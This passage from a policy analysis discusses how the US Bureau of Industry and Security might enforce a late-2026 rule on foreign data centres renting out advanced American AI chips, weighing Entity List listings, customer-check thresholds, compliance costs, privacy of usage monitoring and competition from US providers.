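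For years, the agency has been asking companies to do more. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement, Compliance, Regulatory Efforts Reflect Expanded Role for BIS* reports that the agency's cases led to a record number of convictions in 2023, but that senior officials still called traditional due diligence "not sufficient", especially for companies with complicated distribution networks. Companies that rent out chips through resellers fit that description.

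BIS does not appear to have penalised anyone over remote access to AI chips by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of how well it will enforce the new rule, since most such rentals were lawful until November and existing services have until mid-February to get a licence. Journalists brought the INF Tech and Tencent deals to public attention, which suggests that very large rentals are hard to keep secret, but they are unlikely to report on a reseller with 800 chips.

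BIS's strongest tool may be the Entity List. In 2025 it warned that it could list foreign companies for training models that might support Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* emphasises this warning because BIS could list a company without finding a violation of the EAR. BIS would then not have to prove what an operator knew.

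Listing works better against operators than against their customers. In a report quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2022), Gregory Allen of CSIS complained that Chinese companies could replace their shell companies within days or weeks, while the government took far longer to list them. An operator can change its name just as quickly, but it cannot hide a data centre in Johor, and it will want to buy more American chips.

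### Cost, privacy and lost customers

Cloud companies' complaint about cost is fair if they have to fully investigate every small customer, but it is much weaker for large contracts. If investigating the Singapore company cost $100,000, that would be less than 0.2% of the $63 million it would pay in a year. Greenberg Traurig notes that investors, lenders and major tenants increasingly expect data centres to document their compliance anyway.

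BIS could therefore let operators run simple automated checks on small customers and require a full ownership check only for rentals above a certain size. That size should be well below the licensing threshold, perhaps a quarter of it, or about 190 H100s. Otherwise a customer could avoid the full check by splitting a large rental among a few providers.

The privacy objection is stronger against monitoring than against identity checks. A company that asks for 1,000 chips can reasonably expect questions about its owners, much as it would from a bank. It has a better case for refusing to let the operator read its programs or training data, which may be its most valuable secrets. Monitoring only usage records and network patterns is much less intrusive, but a government that collected them from every operator would still learn a lot about foreign companies' research.

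Whether a data centre has reason to fear losing customers to providers that don't ask questions depends on where those providers are. The November 2026 rule applies to data centres with advanced American chips anywhere outside the United States, so an operator in Osaka gains no legal advantage over one in Johor by asking its customers fewer questions, though it might gain business if BIS rarely checks. Clouds that run on Huawei chips have no such duty to BIS, but they cannot yet offer much spare capacity.

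American data centres are the more immediate competition because § 744.24 does not impose a comparable duty on them to check their customers. Applying the same checks to them would remove that advantage.
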